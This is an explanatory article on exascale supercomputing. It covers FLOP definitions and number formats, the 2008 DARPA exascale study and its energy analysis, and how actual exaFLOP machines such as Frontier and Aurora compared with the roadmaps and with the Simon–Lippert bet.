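# Exascale computing roadmaps and forecasts of small exaFLOP machines

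## What is an exaFLOP machine, and what counts as small?

An exaFLOP machine is a computer that performs a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second. If all eight billion people on Earth did one multiplication per second nonstop, they would need about four years to match one second of its work. Governments and companies have published plans for such machines since about 2008. By November 2026, exaFLOP machines held the top five places in the public ranking of supercomputers, and each filled a hall and used as much electricity as a small town. Some forecasters expected machines of the same speed to shrink to the size of a cabinet, then to fit on a desk, and eventually to be roughly the size of a shoebox. They used that expectation to predict when machine intelligence would arrive.

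How close the world is to a small exaFLOP machine depends heavily on the definition of "exaFLOP" and somewhat on the definition of "small".

### Speed and total work

A FLOP is a floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Many chips multiply and add in a single step, which engineers count as two operations (Lemieux and Overton, 2026, *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*). The prefixes giga (10^9), tera (10^12), peta (10^15), exa (10^18) and zetta (10^21) increase by factors of a thousand. Teraflop, petaflop and exaflop look like amounts of work but are commonly used for speeds, so an exaflop usually means 10^18 operations per second.

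Total work is a separate quantity from speed. Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, solved a system of 28,773,888 linear equations as a speed test. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) gives the operation count as about 2/3 × N^3 for N equations in N unknowns. For Aurora's system, that is roughly 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which takes about 4.4 hours at the machine's 1.012 exaflops. A one-teraflop computer would need about 500 years, if it had enough memory.

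Training an AI model requires a certain total amount of computation, which a slower machine can complete by running longer. Inference, which means running the finished model, often has to keep pace with a conversation or a moving robot, so it is harder to make up for a slow machine by waiting longer.

### Number formats

A number format sets how many bits each number gets. One bit holds the sign, a few hold the exponent, and the rest hold the significant digits. FP64 uses 64 bits and is precise to 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. FP16 is precise to 11 binary digits, or a little over three decimal digits. FP4 is precise to two binary digits. *ScaleSweep* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, lists the only magnitudes FP4 can represent: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Scientific simulation mostly uses FP64, while AI mostly uses formats with 16 bits or fewer.

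The effect shows up in a single multiplication, 2.7 × 1.3, whose true answer is 3.51:

| Format | 2.7 becomes | 1.3 becomes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 2.7, to about 16 digits | 1.3, to about 16 digits | 3.51, to about 16 digits |
| FP16 | 2.6992 | 1.2998 | 3.5078 |
| FP4 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The FP4 answer is 28% too large. FP4 would round the 4.5 to 4, but chips usually keep products in a wider format while adding them. Numbers beyond 6 need a scale factor. In NVIDIA's version of FP4, every block of 16 numbers shares one 8-bit multiplier. If the multiplier is 100, a stored 3 represents 300.

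Arithmetic this crude would ruin most physics simulations, but neural networks tolerate it surprisingly well. Lemieux and Overton suggest that this is because neural networks draw on large collections of data, so no single value matters much. In image recognition, for example, the exact colour of one pixel matters less than how colours change across a patch. A very small network in their article made no mistakes in a 4-bit format. In a second test, narrow formats reduced accuracy by a small but measurable amount.

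Lower-precision arithmetic needs fewer logic gates and less energy. To multiply two numbers, a chip in effect combines every binary digit of one with every digit of the other, so the number of gates grows with the square of the digit count. By that rule, an FP64 multiplier needs 53 × 53 = 2,809 digit products and an FP4 multiplier needs four. The real saving is smaller because the adders and shifters around the multiplier do not shrink as fast. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *TransDot*, laid out an arithmetic unit for a 12-nanometre chip process and calculated that its energy use per operation roughly halves with each halving of the number width, from 3.75 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in 32-bit arithmetic to 1.80 in FP16, 0.84 in an 8-bit format and 0.41 in FP4.

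Moving numbers takes far more energy than multiplying them. According to Lemieux and Overton, a 32-bit multiplication on a 7-nanometre chip takes 1.3 picojoules, while fetching 64 bits from off-chip high-bandwidth memory takes 350 picojoules. Those 64 bits can hold one FP64 number or sixteen FP4 numbers.

An exaflop in FP4 and an exaflop in FP64 are different achievements, and chipmakers have been giving up some FP64 speed to pursue FP4 speed. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon report in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* that peak FP64 speed on matrix arithmetic fell from 67 to 40 to 33 teraflops over three generations of NVIDIA processors, while FP16 speed rose from 989 to 4,000. NVIDIA rates its current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, at 2.5 exaflops in FP4 and 2.4 petaflops in FP64, about a thousand times less. Lux, a new supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, peaks at 40 exaflops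 in FP4 but only 0.317 in FP64 (Tom's Hardware, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers, up 14%*, 2026), so whether it counts as an exaFLOP machine depends on the format.

There is also no agreed way to convert low-precision operations into 64-bit ones. In *Zetta-what and Zetta-how*, a talk at a modelling workshop, Kaplan (2025) asked whether engineers should count low-precision operations directly or work out how many 64-bit operations they replace. In *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery*, Agullo, Anzt and colleagues (2026) hope the field will stop quoting raw operations per second and look instead at how much information a machine processes for a given time and energy.

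### Peak speed and measured speed

The speed on a product sheet is normally a theoretical peak, which Netlib's *Theoretical Peak Performance* defines as the "speed that the vendor is guaranteed never to exceed". It is calculated by multiplying the operations a chip can finish per clock tick by the number of ticks per second. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an old Intel processor that finished 4 operations per tick at 1.5 billion ticks per second, for a peak of 6 gigaflops.

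AI chips also have "sparse" ratings, which assume that a fixed share of the numbers in a calculation are zeros. The chip skips the operations on those zeros, but the rating still counts them. A "dense" rating counts only the operations the chip would carry out. NVIDIA rates the DGX Station, a desk-side computer, at 20 petaflops sparse and 15 dense in FP4. For FP16, its datasheet gives only the sparse figure, so a reader who compares it with a dense figure from another datasheet will unknowingly overstate the DGX Station's relative performance.

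Measured speed comes from running a program. The standard program for supercomputers is High Performance Linpack (HPL), and the TOP500 list has used Linpack results to rank the world's fastest public machines twice a year since 1993. HPL solves a huge system of linear equations with random coefficients by eliminating unknowns. The size of the system determines the number of operations, and dividing that number by the running time gives the speed. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* require FP64 throughout. They exclude shortcuts that reduce the operation count, methods that solve in low precision and then refine the answer, and software that emulates floating-point arithmetic with integers.

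Those exclusions matter more each year. A sister benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets the machine do most of the work in lower-precision formats, such as 16-bit, and then correct the answer to FP64 accuracy. Aurora scores 11.64 exaflops on HPL-MxP, compared with 1.012 under HPL's strict rules. Another method, emulation, uses several short numbers together to represent one long one. It can be fast and accurate, but Agullo and colleagues caution that the result may have a narrower range than true FP64 and round differently.

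Machines also differ in how much of their peak speed they deliver. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists Aurora's HPL speed as 51% of its peak and that of JUPITER, a German machine at 1.000 exaflop, as 82%. HPL's regular work makes high speeds easier to reach. On HPCG, a benchmark that depends much more on memory and communication, the American machine El Capitan reaches 17.41 petaflops, about 1% of its HPL speed of 1.809 exaflops. Published FP4 speeds are nearly always peaks, so an FP4 exaflop on a product sheet usually differs from an FP64 exaflop on the TOP500 both in number format and in not having been measured.

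### Four size classes

"Small" needs a limit on power as well as on volume. Four classes cover the machines that the roadmaps and forecasts describe:

| Class | Power | Space | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | megawatts | a machine hall | JUPITER, 15.8 megawatts |
| Rack | roughly 100 kilowatts | one tall cabinet | Vera Rubin NVL72, about 180 kilowatts |
| Desk | about 1.5 kilowatts | a tower case | DGX Station, 1.6 kilowatts |
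| Hand-held | a few watts | a pocket | a phone |

The rack figure is based on NVIDIA's plan for 40,000 processors on a 100-megawatt site, with 72 processors per rack, and includes each rack's share of the power used by the site's other equipment. The desk limit is the power a wall outlet can supply. A DGX Station uses up to 1.6 kilowatts, which the server hardware review site ServeTheHome describes as all that a North American 120-volt outlet can provide. European sockets can supply about twice as much, but that makes little difference when the gaps to close are factors of dozens or thousands. A shoebox-sized machine that plugs into the wall also belongs in the desk class because it has the same power limit, though its smaller surface makes it harder to cool.

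One formula connects speed to size:

power = speed ÷ energy efficiency

Dividing a machine's speed in operations per second by its energy efficiency in operations per joule gives its power draw in watts. KAIROS, a machine in Toulouse, leads TOP500's efficiency ranking with 73.28 billion FP64 operations per joule. At that efficiency, an FP64 exaflop machine draws 13.6 megawatts and needs a building. The DGX Station's dense FP4 rating implies 9.4 trillion operations per joule, at which an FP4 exaflop machine draws 107 kilowatts and fits in a rack. The comparison favours FP4 a little, because KAIROS's figure is a measurement and the DGX Station's is a peak.

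An exaFLOP machine running on 1.6 kilowatts must perform 625 trillion operations per joule. That is 67 times the DGX Station's rating in FP4 and about 8,500 times what KAIROS achieves in FP64. A 5-watt hand-held machine would have to be another 320 times more efficient.

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so heat usually limits how small a machine can be before the volume of its parts does. An FP4 exaflop takes 67 DGX Station processors, which would fit in a suitcase without their boards and cooling. When running, the 67 machines give off as much heat as 70 domestic fan heaters, and the pumps, pipes and radiators needed to remove it take up much more room than the silicon. Supermicro's version of the desk-side machine already needs liquid cooling for a single processor. Packing the processors more densely doesn't reduce the heat, so an exaFLOP machine can move down a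 class only by doing more operations per joule.

### The forecast

The forecast that links these machines to AI is a chain of four claims:

1. Exascale machines arrive on the schedule that the roadmaps set.
2. They then shrink as earlier supercomputers did, from a building to a rack and on to a desk.
3. Their speed matches that of a human brain.
4. Machine intelligence therefore follows.

The first two are engineering claims, and the record of what companies built can settle much of them. The third rests on estimates of the brain's computing speed that differ by many orders of magnitude. The fourth is an inference that would need support even if the other three were certain. This general type of reasoning is still used. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), for example, projects future computing capacity from trends in processor speed, though it acknowledges that future AI systems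 may do most of their work without floating-point arithmetic.

The chain of reasoning can also break unnoticed if the number format changes partway through. The exaflops in the early roadmaps were FP64, while the rack that reaches an exaflop today does so in FP4. If the first claim comes from supercomputers and the second from AI hardware, both can be true, but they concern different quantities and don't give a schedule for either. Estimates of the brain's speed make this worse because they seldom specify a number format.

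People concerned with AI care about the first two links because who can own fast machines depends partly on when they arrive and how large they are. Five US companies held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, as ITPro reported in *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), and a government would find machines on desks much harder to track than data centres. They care about the third and fourth links because, if brain-like speed were enough to produce intelligence, hardware trends would show how much time is left to make it safe.

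## What did the 2008 exascale study predict, and how did it reason?

In 2007, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked Peter Kogge, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, to find out whether engineers could build an exaFLOP machine by 2015. The machine had to run on 20 megawatts and fit in 500 racks. Kogge assembled a panel, which projected the chips of 2015 from industry roadmaps and designed a machine around them. The best design would have needed 583 racks and 67 megawatts. A later, more careful count of the energy used to move data raised the power estimate to about 500 megawatts.

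### The question and the panel

Kogge (2011) recalls in *The Tops in Flops* that DARPA wanted a thousandfold gain in half the time it had taken to go from teraflops to petaflops. The first petaflop machine appeared on the TOP500 list in June 2008, after the panel had finished its meetings. In *An Overview of Exascale Architecture Challenges*, Sterling and Kogge (2008) estimated that an exaflop machine built with the parts then on sale would require more than 100,000 racks, about 5 gigawatts and $25 billion. Meeting DARPA's limits therefore meant cutting power by a factor of 250 and space by a factor of 200 within seven years.

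According to panel member Lucas's slides, *DARPA ExaScale Computing Study*, the aim was to identify the research that the government had to fund so that computer makers could credibly decide, around 2011, to start developing products. DARPA did not expect to order the machine right away.

The panel had 22 members: 11 academics, 6 from companies and other organisations outside academia, and 5 with government ties. Intel, IBM, Cray, Hewlett-Packard and the memory maker Micron each had someone on it. They met at least ten times in the second half of 2007, and DARPA released their 278-page report in October 2008. *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010) reprints it in full with three follow-up studies on software, reliability and small military computers.

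### Exascale in three sizes

The panel did not use "exascale" to mean "exaflop". It meant a thousandfold gain over current machines of the same size. In *Exascale Computing* (2009), a set of slides on the study, Kogge lists three sizes. Dividing the 20-megawatt limit by a thousand, and then by a thousand again, gives the matching power targets:

| Size | Speed | Space | Power | Operations per joule |
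|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 1 exaflop | 500 racks | 20 megawatts | 50 billion |
| Departmental | 1 petaflop | one or two cabinets | 20 kilowatts | 50 billion |
| Embedded | 1 teraflop | a box of circuit boards | 20 watts | 50 billion |

The last column is speed divided by power. For the data centre, this is 10^18 ÷ (20 × 10^6) = 5 × 10^10, and the result is the same in the other two rows because speed and power shrink by the same factor. This target is equivalent to 20 picojoules per operation. Since all three sizes need the same energy efficiency, Richards and Campbell expected that technology efficient enough for the largest machine would also make the smaller two possible.

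The smallest class was meant for vehicles, aircraft and sensors. Georgia Tech's entry in DARPA's 2007 driverless-car race needed about 550 megaflops, but Richards and Campbell estimated that a vehicle with more advanced vision and planning software could need up to 16 petaflops.

An "exascale rack" in the study's sense runs at a petaflop, so anyone forecasting small exaFLOP machines who takes it to mean an exaflop in a rack will be off by a factor of a thousand. The panel did not forecast an exaflop on a desk, which would take 12,500 times the energy efficiency that DARPA was asking for.

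### From chip roadmaps to whole machines

The panel started with the machines and chips of 2007 and projected each component forward. Its main source was the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the chip industry's shared forecast of transistor sizes, voltages and memory densities. The panel then combined the projected parts into reference designs, added up their speed and power, and compared the totals with DARPA's limits.

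The most important projection was the energy a circuit uses each time it switches on and off. This energy equals C × V^2, where C is the circuit's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Smaller circuits have less capacitance, and until about 2004 each generation also ran at a lower voltage. Halving both the size and the voltage cut the energy to 1/2 × 1/4, or an eighth. Then voltages levelled off near 1 volt, because tiny transistors leak current and switch unreliably if the voltage drops much further. After that, halving the size only halved the energy. In Kogge's chart, switching energy fell by a factor of 330 up to the 90-nanometre chips of 2004, but the ITRS projected only another factor of 15 over the following two decades.

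Heat also stopped clock speeds from rising much beyond 3 billion ticks per second. From then on, a faster machine needed more processor cores, the parts of a chip that each run their own instructions.

Two of the three reference designs continued existing lines of machines. The "heavyweight" design used descendants of ordinary server processors, and the "lightweight" one used simpler, slower, low-power chips like those in IBM's Blue Gene. *Yearly Update* (Kogge and Resnick, 2014) lists the rules for the heavyweight design year by year. The rules start with a two-core Opteron processor from 2004 and hold the chip's area at 220 square millimetres, so as transistors shrink, the chip holds 60 cores in 2015 and 192 in 2020. Each core performs 8 operations per clock cycle, a board holds 16 processors, a rack holds 32 boards, and the machine has 600 racks.

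Multiplying these numbers shows why the panel doubted 2015:

- 2015: 60 × 8 × 16 × 32 × 600 = 147 million operations per tick
- 2020: 192 × 8 × 16 × 32 × 600 = 472 million operations per tick

To reach an exaflop, the 2015 machine would have to run at 6.8 GHz, more than twice the practical limit. The 2020 machine would need only 2.1 GHz, an ordinary speed. But the rules allow each 2020 rack to draw 258 kilowatts, so 600 racks could use up to 155 megawatts. Kogge and Resnick concede that it may not be feasible to combine that many racks with that much power per rack.

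The panel used two models for the power used by memory and networking because nobody knew how fast it would grow. The optimistic model kept the power of each memory chip and of the network hardware constant, however much data they carried, while the pessimistic model assumed that memory and network power would grow in proportion to speed. When Kogge and Resnick compared the projections with real machines from 2008 to 2012, the machines' energy per operation was between the two projections. This supports the method, though only over four years.

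None of the study's three designs used graphics processors, which have far more arithmetic units than ordinary processors and later powered the machines that reached an exaflop. Kogge added graphics processors in later updates.

### The clean-sheet design

Neither evolutionary design came near an exaflop on 20 megawatts, so the panel also considered one built on chips designed from scratch. William Dally, then at Stanford and later NVIDIA's chief scientist, worked out most of this third design.

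He began with the voltage. Running the chip at 0.5 volts instead of 1 cuts the energy per switch to a quarter. In exchange, the chip runs more slowly, at 1.5 billion ticks per second, and makes more errors. To make up for the slow clock, the design uses a huge number of cores:

| Level | Made of | Peak speed in FP64 |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 4 arithmetic units | 6 gigaflops |
| Chip | 742 cores | 4.45 teraflops |
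| Node | 1 processor chip, 16 memory chips | 4.45 teraflops |
| Group | 12 nodes, 12 routers | 53.4 teraflops |
| Rack | 32 groups | 1.71 petaflops |
| Machine | 583 racks | 0.997 exaflops |

Each arithmetic unit performs one operation per tick, so a core performs 4 × 1.5 billion = 6 billion operations per second. The remaining rows are calculated by multiplication. The full machine has about 224,000 processor chips and 166 million cores.

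The design exceeds the limit on racks by 17%, which Kogge considered reasonable for a world-class computing centre. Its more serious failure was power, which came to 67 megawatts (68 on some of Kogge's slides), or about 15 billion operations per joule instead of 50 billion. At this efficiency, the rack-sized petaflop machine misses its target by the same factor, using 67 kilowatts instead of 20. DARPA's follow-on rack programme allowed 57 kilowatts.

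Only 16% of the 67 megawatts goes to arithmetic. Memory takes 29%, the connections between chips and racks take another 29%, and 26% leaks through idle transistors.

Even these figures depend on generous assumptions. The panel assumed that the energy needed to access a bit of memory would fall by a factor of 60. It also assumed that programs would find nearly all their data close by, with only one memory fetch in 12 going to the memory chips next to the processor and one in 40 to another node. Kogge says real programs always do worse than this. Snir, Gropp and Kogge (2011), in *Exascale Research*, add that the design left out standard features such as error correction in memory.

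### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

At an exaflop, every picojoule per operation adds one megawatt to the machine's power draw, because 10^18 operations per second × 10^-12 joules = 10^6 watts. The 20-megawatt limit therefore allows 20 picojoules for everything an operation involves.

When the panel met, arithmetic circuits alone used about 70 picojoules per operation, or 70 megawatts for an exaFLOP machine. Kogge expected this to fall to between 5 and 10 picojoules within a decade, comfortably within the power budget. But an FP64 operation reads two 64-bit numbers and produces a third, so the machine also has to move almost 200 bits, often several times. Including the energy for that movement, he estimated that a conventional design would need 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation at best by 2015, or 1 to 10 gigawatts for an exaFLOP machine.

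The reason is the distance data travels. An arithmetic unit is tiny, but its inputs may come from the far side of the chip, a separate memory chip or a rack across the room. Sending a bit means charging a wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. Smaller transistors reduce the energy needed for arithmetic, but they don't bring the memory chips or the racks much closer.

JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, projected in *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013) that the energy needed for an FP64 operation would fall from 25 picojoules to 4 by 2020, while the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from memory would fall from 1,200 picojoules to 320. A fetch would then use 80 times as much energy as an operation, up from about 50 times. The memory forecast is close to the 350 picojoules that Lemieux and Overton give for high-bandwidth memory in 2026.

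*Hardware Evolution Trends of Extreme Scale Computing* (Kogge, 2011) gives the energy needed to read a number from each place it might be stored in the clean-sheet design. A cache is a small, fast memory on the processor chip.

| Location of the number | Energy to read it | Compared with a 10-picojoule operation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest cache | 39 picojoules | 4 times |
| Larger caches on the chip | 385 picojoules | 39 times |
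| Memory chips in the same node | 1,380 picojoules | 138 times |
| Memory in another node | 13,819 picojoules | 1,382 times |

The last kind of read takes 18 steps by Kogge's count. The processor checks its own caches, then sends a request across the chip and out to a router. The request passes through several more routers to the other node, which reads the number from its memory and sends it back the same way.

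Kogge then applied these costs to Linpack, the equation-solving program behind the TOP500 ranking. Its main step multiplies one row of numbers by a constant and adds the result to another row, which takes two operations for each number updated. Updating 352 numbers therefore takes 704 operations. To supply them, the machine makes:

- 8 reads from other nodes, costing 110,552 picojoules
- 88 reads from the node's own memory, costing 121,400
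- 264 reads from the nearest cache, costing 10,425
- 352 writes to cache, costing 13,900
- 88 transfers from cache back to memory, costing 78,380

Moving the data takes about 334,700 picojoules in total, or 475 for each operation, while the operation itself takes 10. At an exaflop, that is 475 megawatts for moving data and 10 for arithmetic, close to the 500 megawatts that Kogge quotes from a later study. Snir and colleagues put the figure at more than 400 megawatts and attribute it to *Facing the Exascale Energy Wall* (Kogge, La Fratta and Vance, 2010), which also looks for ways to reduce the energy use, such as moving the computation to the data.

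The two totals, 67 and roughly 500 megawatts, describe much the same hardware. Most of the gap comes from how often a program has to fetch distant data, which Linpack does less than most scientific software. So a machine's power draw at a given speed depends on the program as well as the chips, and a forecast based only on the energy used for arithmetic can be far too optimistic. In an extreme example from JASON, engineers in 2013 could have designed an exaFLOP machine that ran on 25 megawatts, but only by leaving out the memory, which would have made it almost useless.

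### Concurrency, memory and resilience

The panel named three obstacles besides power. One was concurrency, the number of operations a machine must perform at the same time. Clock speeds had stopped rising, so a faster machine had to do more operations at once. If chips run at about a billion cycles per second, an exaFLOP machine has to complete about a billion operations in every cycle. A fetch from memory can take hundreds of cycles, so each core needs other work to do while it waits. Kogge estimated that programs would have to supply 10 to 100 times as many streams of instructions as there were cores, or billions of streams for 166 million cores. *Extraordinary Concurrency as the Only Game in Town* (2008), a blog post on the report's release, singled out the need for concurrency as the report's most striking message.

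Programmers were already struggling with far fewer cores. Kogge says realistic applications used only 5 to 10% of a supercomputer's peak speed, and he expected that share to drop as machines grew. A machine with a thousand times the peak speed might do only 10 to 100 times as much useful work, so engineers could nominally meet DARPA's target and still disappoint the scientists who used the machine.

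The clean-sheet design has little memory because more would have been too expensive and used too much power. It has 3.6 petabytes, or 0.0036 bytes for each operation per second. Supercomputer designers traditionally hoped for one byte, nearly 300 times as much. JASON calculated that this much memory would cost $5 billion at 2013 prices and still about $1 billion in 2020. The budget for a whole machine was typically $100–200 million. By JASON's figures, petascale machines have about 0.3 petabytes, so the exascale design is a thousand times as fast with only 12 times the memory. Simulations that need a finer grid must hold more numbers in memory, so they gain much less than the thousandfold speedup suggests.

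Resilience means continuing to work when parts fail. The design has more than 4 million chips with almost a billion electrical contacts between them, so failures would be frequent even if each part were very reliable. Snir and colleagues give an average of 40 minutes between interruptions. Supercomputers usually handle failures by periodically saving a copy of their memory, called a checkpoint, and restarting from the latest one. This stops working when failures come too quickly. At 1.5 terabytes per second, saving the machine's 3.6 petabytes of memory takes 40 minutes, so it would typically fail about as soon as it finished saving. Richards and Campbell report that large machines already lost 20% or more of their capacity to failures and recovery, and that an exascale machine using the same methods could lose all of it.

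Easing one obstacle can also make another worse, so improving the arithmetic alone would not have been enough. Lowering the voltage saves energy but causes more errors, and the extra circuits that catch those errors use energy. Slower clocks also save energy, but they require more cores and therefore more concurrency. Adding memory helps programs but uses more power. Kogge estimated that 30 times as much memory would at least double the power used for memory.

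### The dates

The panel's firmest prediction was that no exaFLOP machine would be built within DARPA's limits by 2015. Kogge thought building one would take a coordinated effort of a decade or more, and warned that it might not be possible in the foreseeable future.

The other date came from the evolutionary designs. Kogge wrote that engineers could reach an exaflop "at best 2020ish" by continuing existing trends. That machine would have little memory and would not have to meet the 20-megawatt limit, so it differed from the one DARPA had asked about. An exaFLOP machine first appeared on the TOP500 list in 2022.

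When JASON revisited the question in 2013, it considered an exaflop of peak speed on 20 megawatts likely within six to ten years, if buyers accepted limited memory. But its chart of energy trends, which included the more efficient machines with graphics processors, suggested that computers might not reach the necessary 20 picojoules per operation until 2024.

To get around the problem, Kogge also suggested that if rack-sized machines became common, many of them could work together over a network as a "virtual" exaFLOP machine. This would suit only problems that split into independent parts, since the racks would otherwise spend their time and energy exchanging data.

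## When did exascale machines arrive, compared with the roadmaps?

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first exaFLOP machine on the TOP500 list in May 2022. The US Department of Energy had aimed for 2018. Most other governments and companies missed their dates too, but the machines that arrived used far less power and space than the 2008 panel had thought possible.

### Promises and outcomes

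All speeds in the table are FP64, and the outcomes are HPL measurements.

| Promise | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy, by 2011 | 1 exaflop on 20 megawatts in 2018 | Frontier: 1.102 exaflops on 21.1 megawatts, May 2022 |
| Intel roadmap slide, 2013 | 1 exaflop in about 2018 | Aurora, the first exaFLOP machine with Intel processors, 2024 |
| Aurora, original plan | 180 petaflops in 2018 | Never built in that form |
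| Aurora, contract of 2019 | 1 exaflop in 2021 | 1.012 exaflops, 2024 |
| Japan | Exascale by 2020 | Fugaku: 0.442 exaflops, 2020 |
| China | Exascale by 2020 | Unlisted machines, reported by 2022; LineShine, 2.198 exaflops, June 2026 |
| European Union | Two exascale machines by 2024 | One so far: JUPITER, 1.000 exaflop, November 2025 |
| Intel, 2021 | 1 zettaflop by 2027 | Fastest listed machine in November 2026: 2.198 exaflops |

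Snir and colleagues recorded the Energy Department's goal in 2011. The 20-megawatt limit came from a budget rule. *Frontier: Exploring Exascale* (Atchley and colleagues, 2023) explains that a supercomputer in 2008 cost about $100 million and lasted five years, so it cost about $20 million a year. A megawatt of electricity cost about $1 million a year, so above 20 megawatts the owner would pay more for power than for the machine.

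Aurora changed the most between plan and delivery. Intel dropped the main processor in the 2018 design, and the Energy Department replaced the order with one for an exaFLOP machine. The new contract relied on chips that did not exist yet. TechPowerUp's *Without Silicon, Intel Scores First Exascale Computer Design Win for Xe Graphics* (2019) lists a "future" Xeon processor and a graphics processor from a line that Intel had not started selling. Aurora passed an exaflop three years after its second target date and six years after its first.

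Europe came closer to its target date but had to change its choice of processor. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported that the two European machines would most likely use a processor developed in the region, but JUPITER gets its speed from NVIDIA processors. In the same article, The Next Platform forecast that El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, would deliver more than 2 exaflops. El Capitan's peak speed is 2.82 exaflops and its HPL speed is 1.809, so it met the forecast only if "deliver" meant peak speed.

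Intel's target date for a zettaflop machine is a year away, but such a machine would have to be 455 times as fast as the current leader on the list. At the efficiency of KAIROS, the most efficient listed machine, an FP64 zettaflop machine would draw 13.6 gigawatts, the output of more than a dozen large nuclear reactors.

### Where "2018" came from

The projected date came mostly from extrapolating past records. *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (Kogge and Dally, 2022) plots the two milestones used for the extrapolation, ASCI Red, which passed a teraflop in 1997, and Roadrunner, which passed a petaflop in 2008. That thousandfold gain in 11 years is a factor of 1.87 a year. Another 11 years at that rate would reach an exaflop in 2019.

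To predict an exaflop machine in 2018, forecasters had to assume that progress would speed up. In a 2013 talk, *Exascale Computing: a fact or a fiction?*, Shekhar Borkar of Intel showed a roadmap on which successive thousandfold increases in speed took 12, 11 and then 10 years. A thousandfold increase in ten years requires speed to double every year. Snir and colleagues put the historical growth in peak speed at a factor of 1.8 a year, and at that rate an exaflop machine would have arrived in early 2020, a little later than forecast.

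The choice of a round number as the goal also mattered. Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory helped organise the first US planning meetings in 2006. In TOP500's *"No Exascale for You!"* (2013), he recalls that the organisers did not want to call the programme "exascale", because the hard part was coping with new chip designs and huge numbers of processors. The head of the Energy Department's science office thought Congress would find "exascale" easier to understand and support. The programme became a race to a fixed speed, and Simon worried that people would call it a failure if it produced excellent science at half an exaflop.

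The historical growth in supercomputer speed came only partly from better chips. By Snir and colleagues' figures, transistor dimensions shrank by about 8% a year while the peak speed of the top machines grew by 80%. Much of the difference came from using more processors and spending more money, neither of which can grow forever. Transistor improvements were also helping less, because voltages had stopped falling and clock speeds had stalled.

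Growth in supercomputer speed began to slow in 2008, just as planners were extrapolating from the earlier trend. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* attributes the slowdown to the end of the old voltage scaling, but also suggests that the exascale goal itself made it worse, because some buyers held on to their budgets while they waited for the new technology. In November 2020, TOP500 reported that the combined speed of all 500 machines had grown 9% in six months, from 2.22 to 2.43 exaflops. At the old rate it would have grown 37%. Going from a petaflop to an exaflop took 14 years, an average growth factor of 1.64 a year.

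A seemingly small change in the growth rate therefore moved the date by three years, and the gap between projected and actual speed keeps widening. If the fastest machine's speed had kept growing by 1.87 times a year after 2008, it would have reached about 100 exaflops by November 2026, about 45 times the speed of the actual leader.

### The Simon–Lippert bet

In 2010 Simon bet $1,000 that nobody would have an exascale machine by 2019. Thomas Lippert, head of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, took the other side. According to Scientific Computing World's *Contrary bets on a computational future*, Lippert offered to double the stakes at a conference in Hamburg on 20 June 2011. He pointed to three newly funded European computing projects and said exascale had the research community's full support. Simon later said that Lippert would win if the machine at the top of the TOP500 had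 an HPL speed above 1 exaflop by November 2019, and that the loser would pay $2,000 or €2,000.

Simon won the bet comfortably. The fastest machine in November 2019 was Summit, Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge, with 148.6 petaflops, about a seventh of what Lippert needed. Frontier reached an exaflop two and a half years after the deadline, and JUPITER, the machine at Lippert's own centre, did so exactly six years after it.

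Several of Simon's reasons turned out to be wrong. He said the most efficient machines needed 1 to 2 megawatts per petaflop, which would put an exaFLOP machine at 1 to 2 gigawatts. Efficiency had recently improved, but he regarded that as a one-time gain from switching to graphics processors and other simple, low-power cores. "There is no more magic," he said. Frontier later used 0.019 megawatts per petaflop, 50 to 100 times less. Simon also expected an HPL run at exascale to tie up the whole machine for five or six days, but Aurora's took 4.4 hours.

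Simon's arguments about money and uncertainty were stronger. In 2013 there were three competing ways to build a supercomputer: conventional high-end processors, large numbers of simple cores, and graphics processors. A centre that chose too early or wrongly would force its users to rewrite their programs. Simon also thought that Congress was providing too little funding. He had complained in 2011 that "everyone is talking about exascale but nobody is doing anything about it". That was a bit harsh, but HPCwire's *What does 2020 look like to you?* (December 2019) still included the orders for Aurora, Frontier and El Capitan in the year's news, so the United States had only just settled who would build its exascale machines when the bet expired.

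The outcome of the bet therefore depends less on physics than it seems to. A forecaster could be badly wrong about energy efficiency and still win, because building a machine requires a buyer as well as a workable design.

### Frontier's first result

Frontier's last cabinet reached Oak Ridge on 18 October 2021. Over the following months, engineers repaired hardware and updated software by day and ran benchmarks at night, according to slides from the Department of Energy (2022). They completed a successful exascale run in May 2022, with little time left to make the June list.

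TOP500 recorded Frontier at 1.102 exaflops and 52.23 billion operations per joule, which implies a power draw of 21.1 megawatts. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Frontier, reports in *Frontier supercomputer debuts as world's fastest, breaking exascale barrier* (2022) that the machine has more than 9,400 nodes and 37,000 graphics processors in 74 cabinets, which occupy 4,000 square feet. The announcement also gives an efficiency of 62.68 billion operations per joule for a small test system built from the same parts.

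Frontier may not have been the first exaFLOP machine, because Chinese centres had stopped submitting results for their largest computers. The Next Platform's *At Long Last, HPC Officially Breaks The Exascale Barrier* (2022) names two of these computers. OceanLight, in Wuxi, was rumoured to peak at 1.3 exaflops and sustain 1.05 on HPL. Tianhe-3, in Tianjin, was said to have the same peak and sustain more than 1 exaflop. In 2025, insideHPC wrote that China was known to have several exascale machines.

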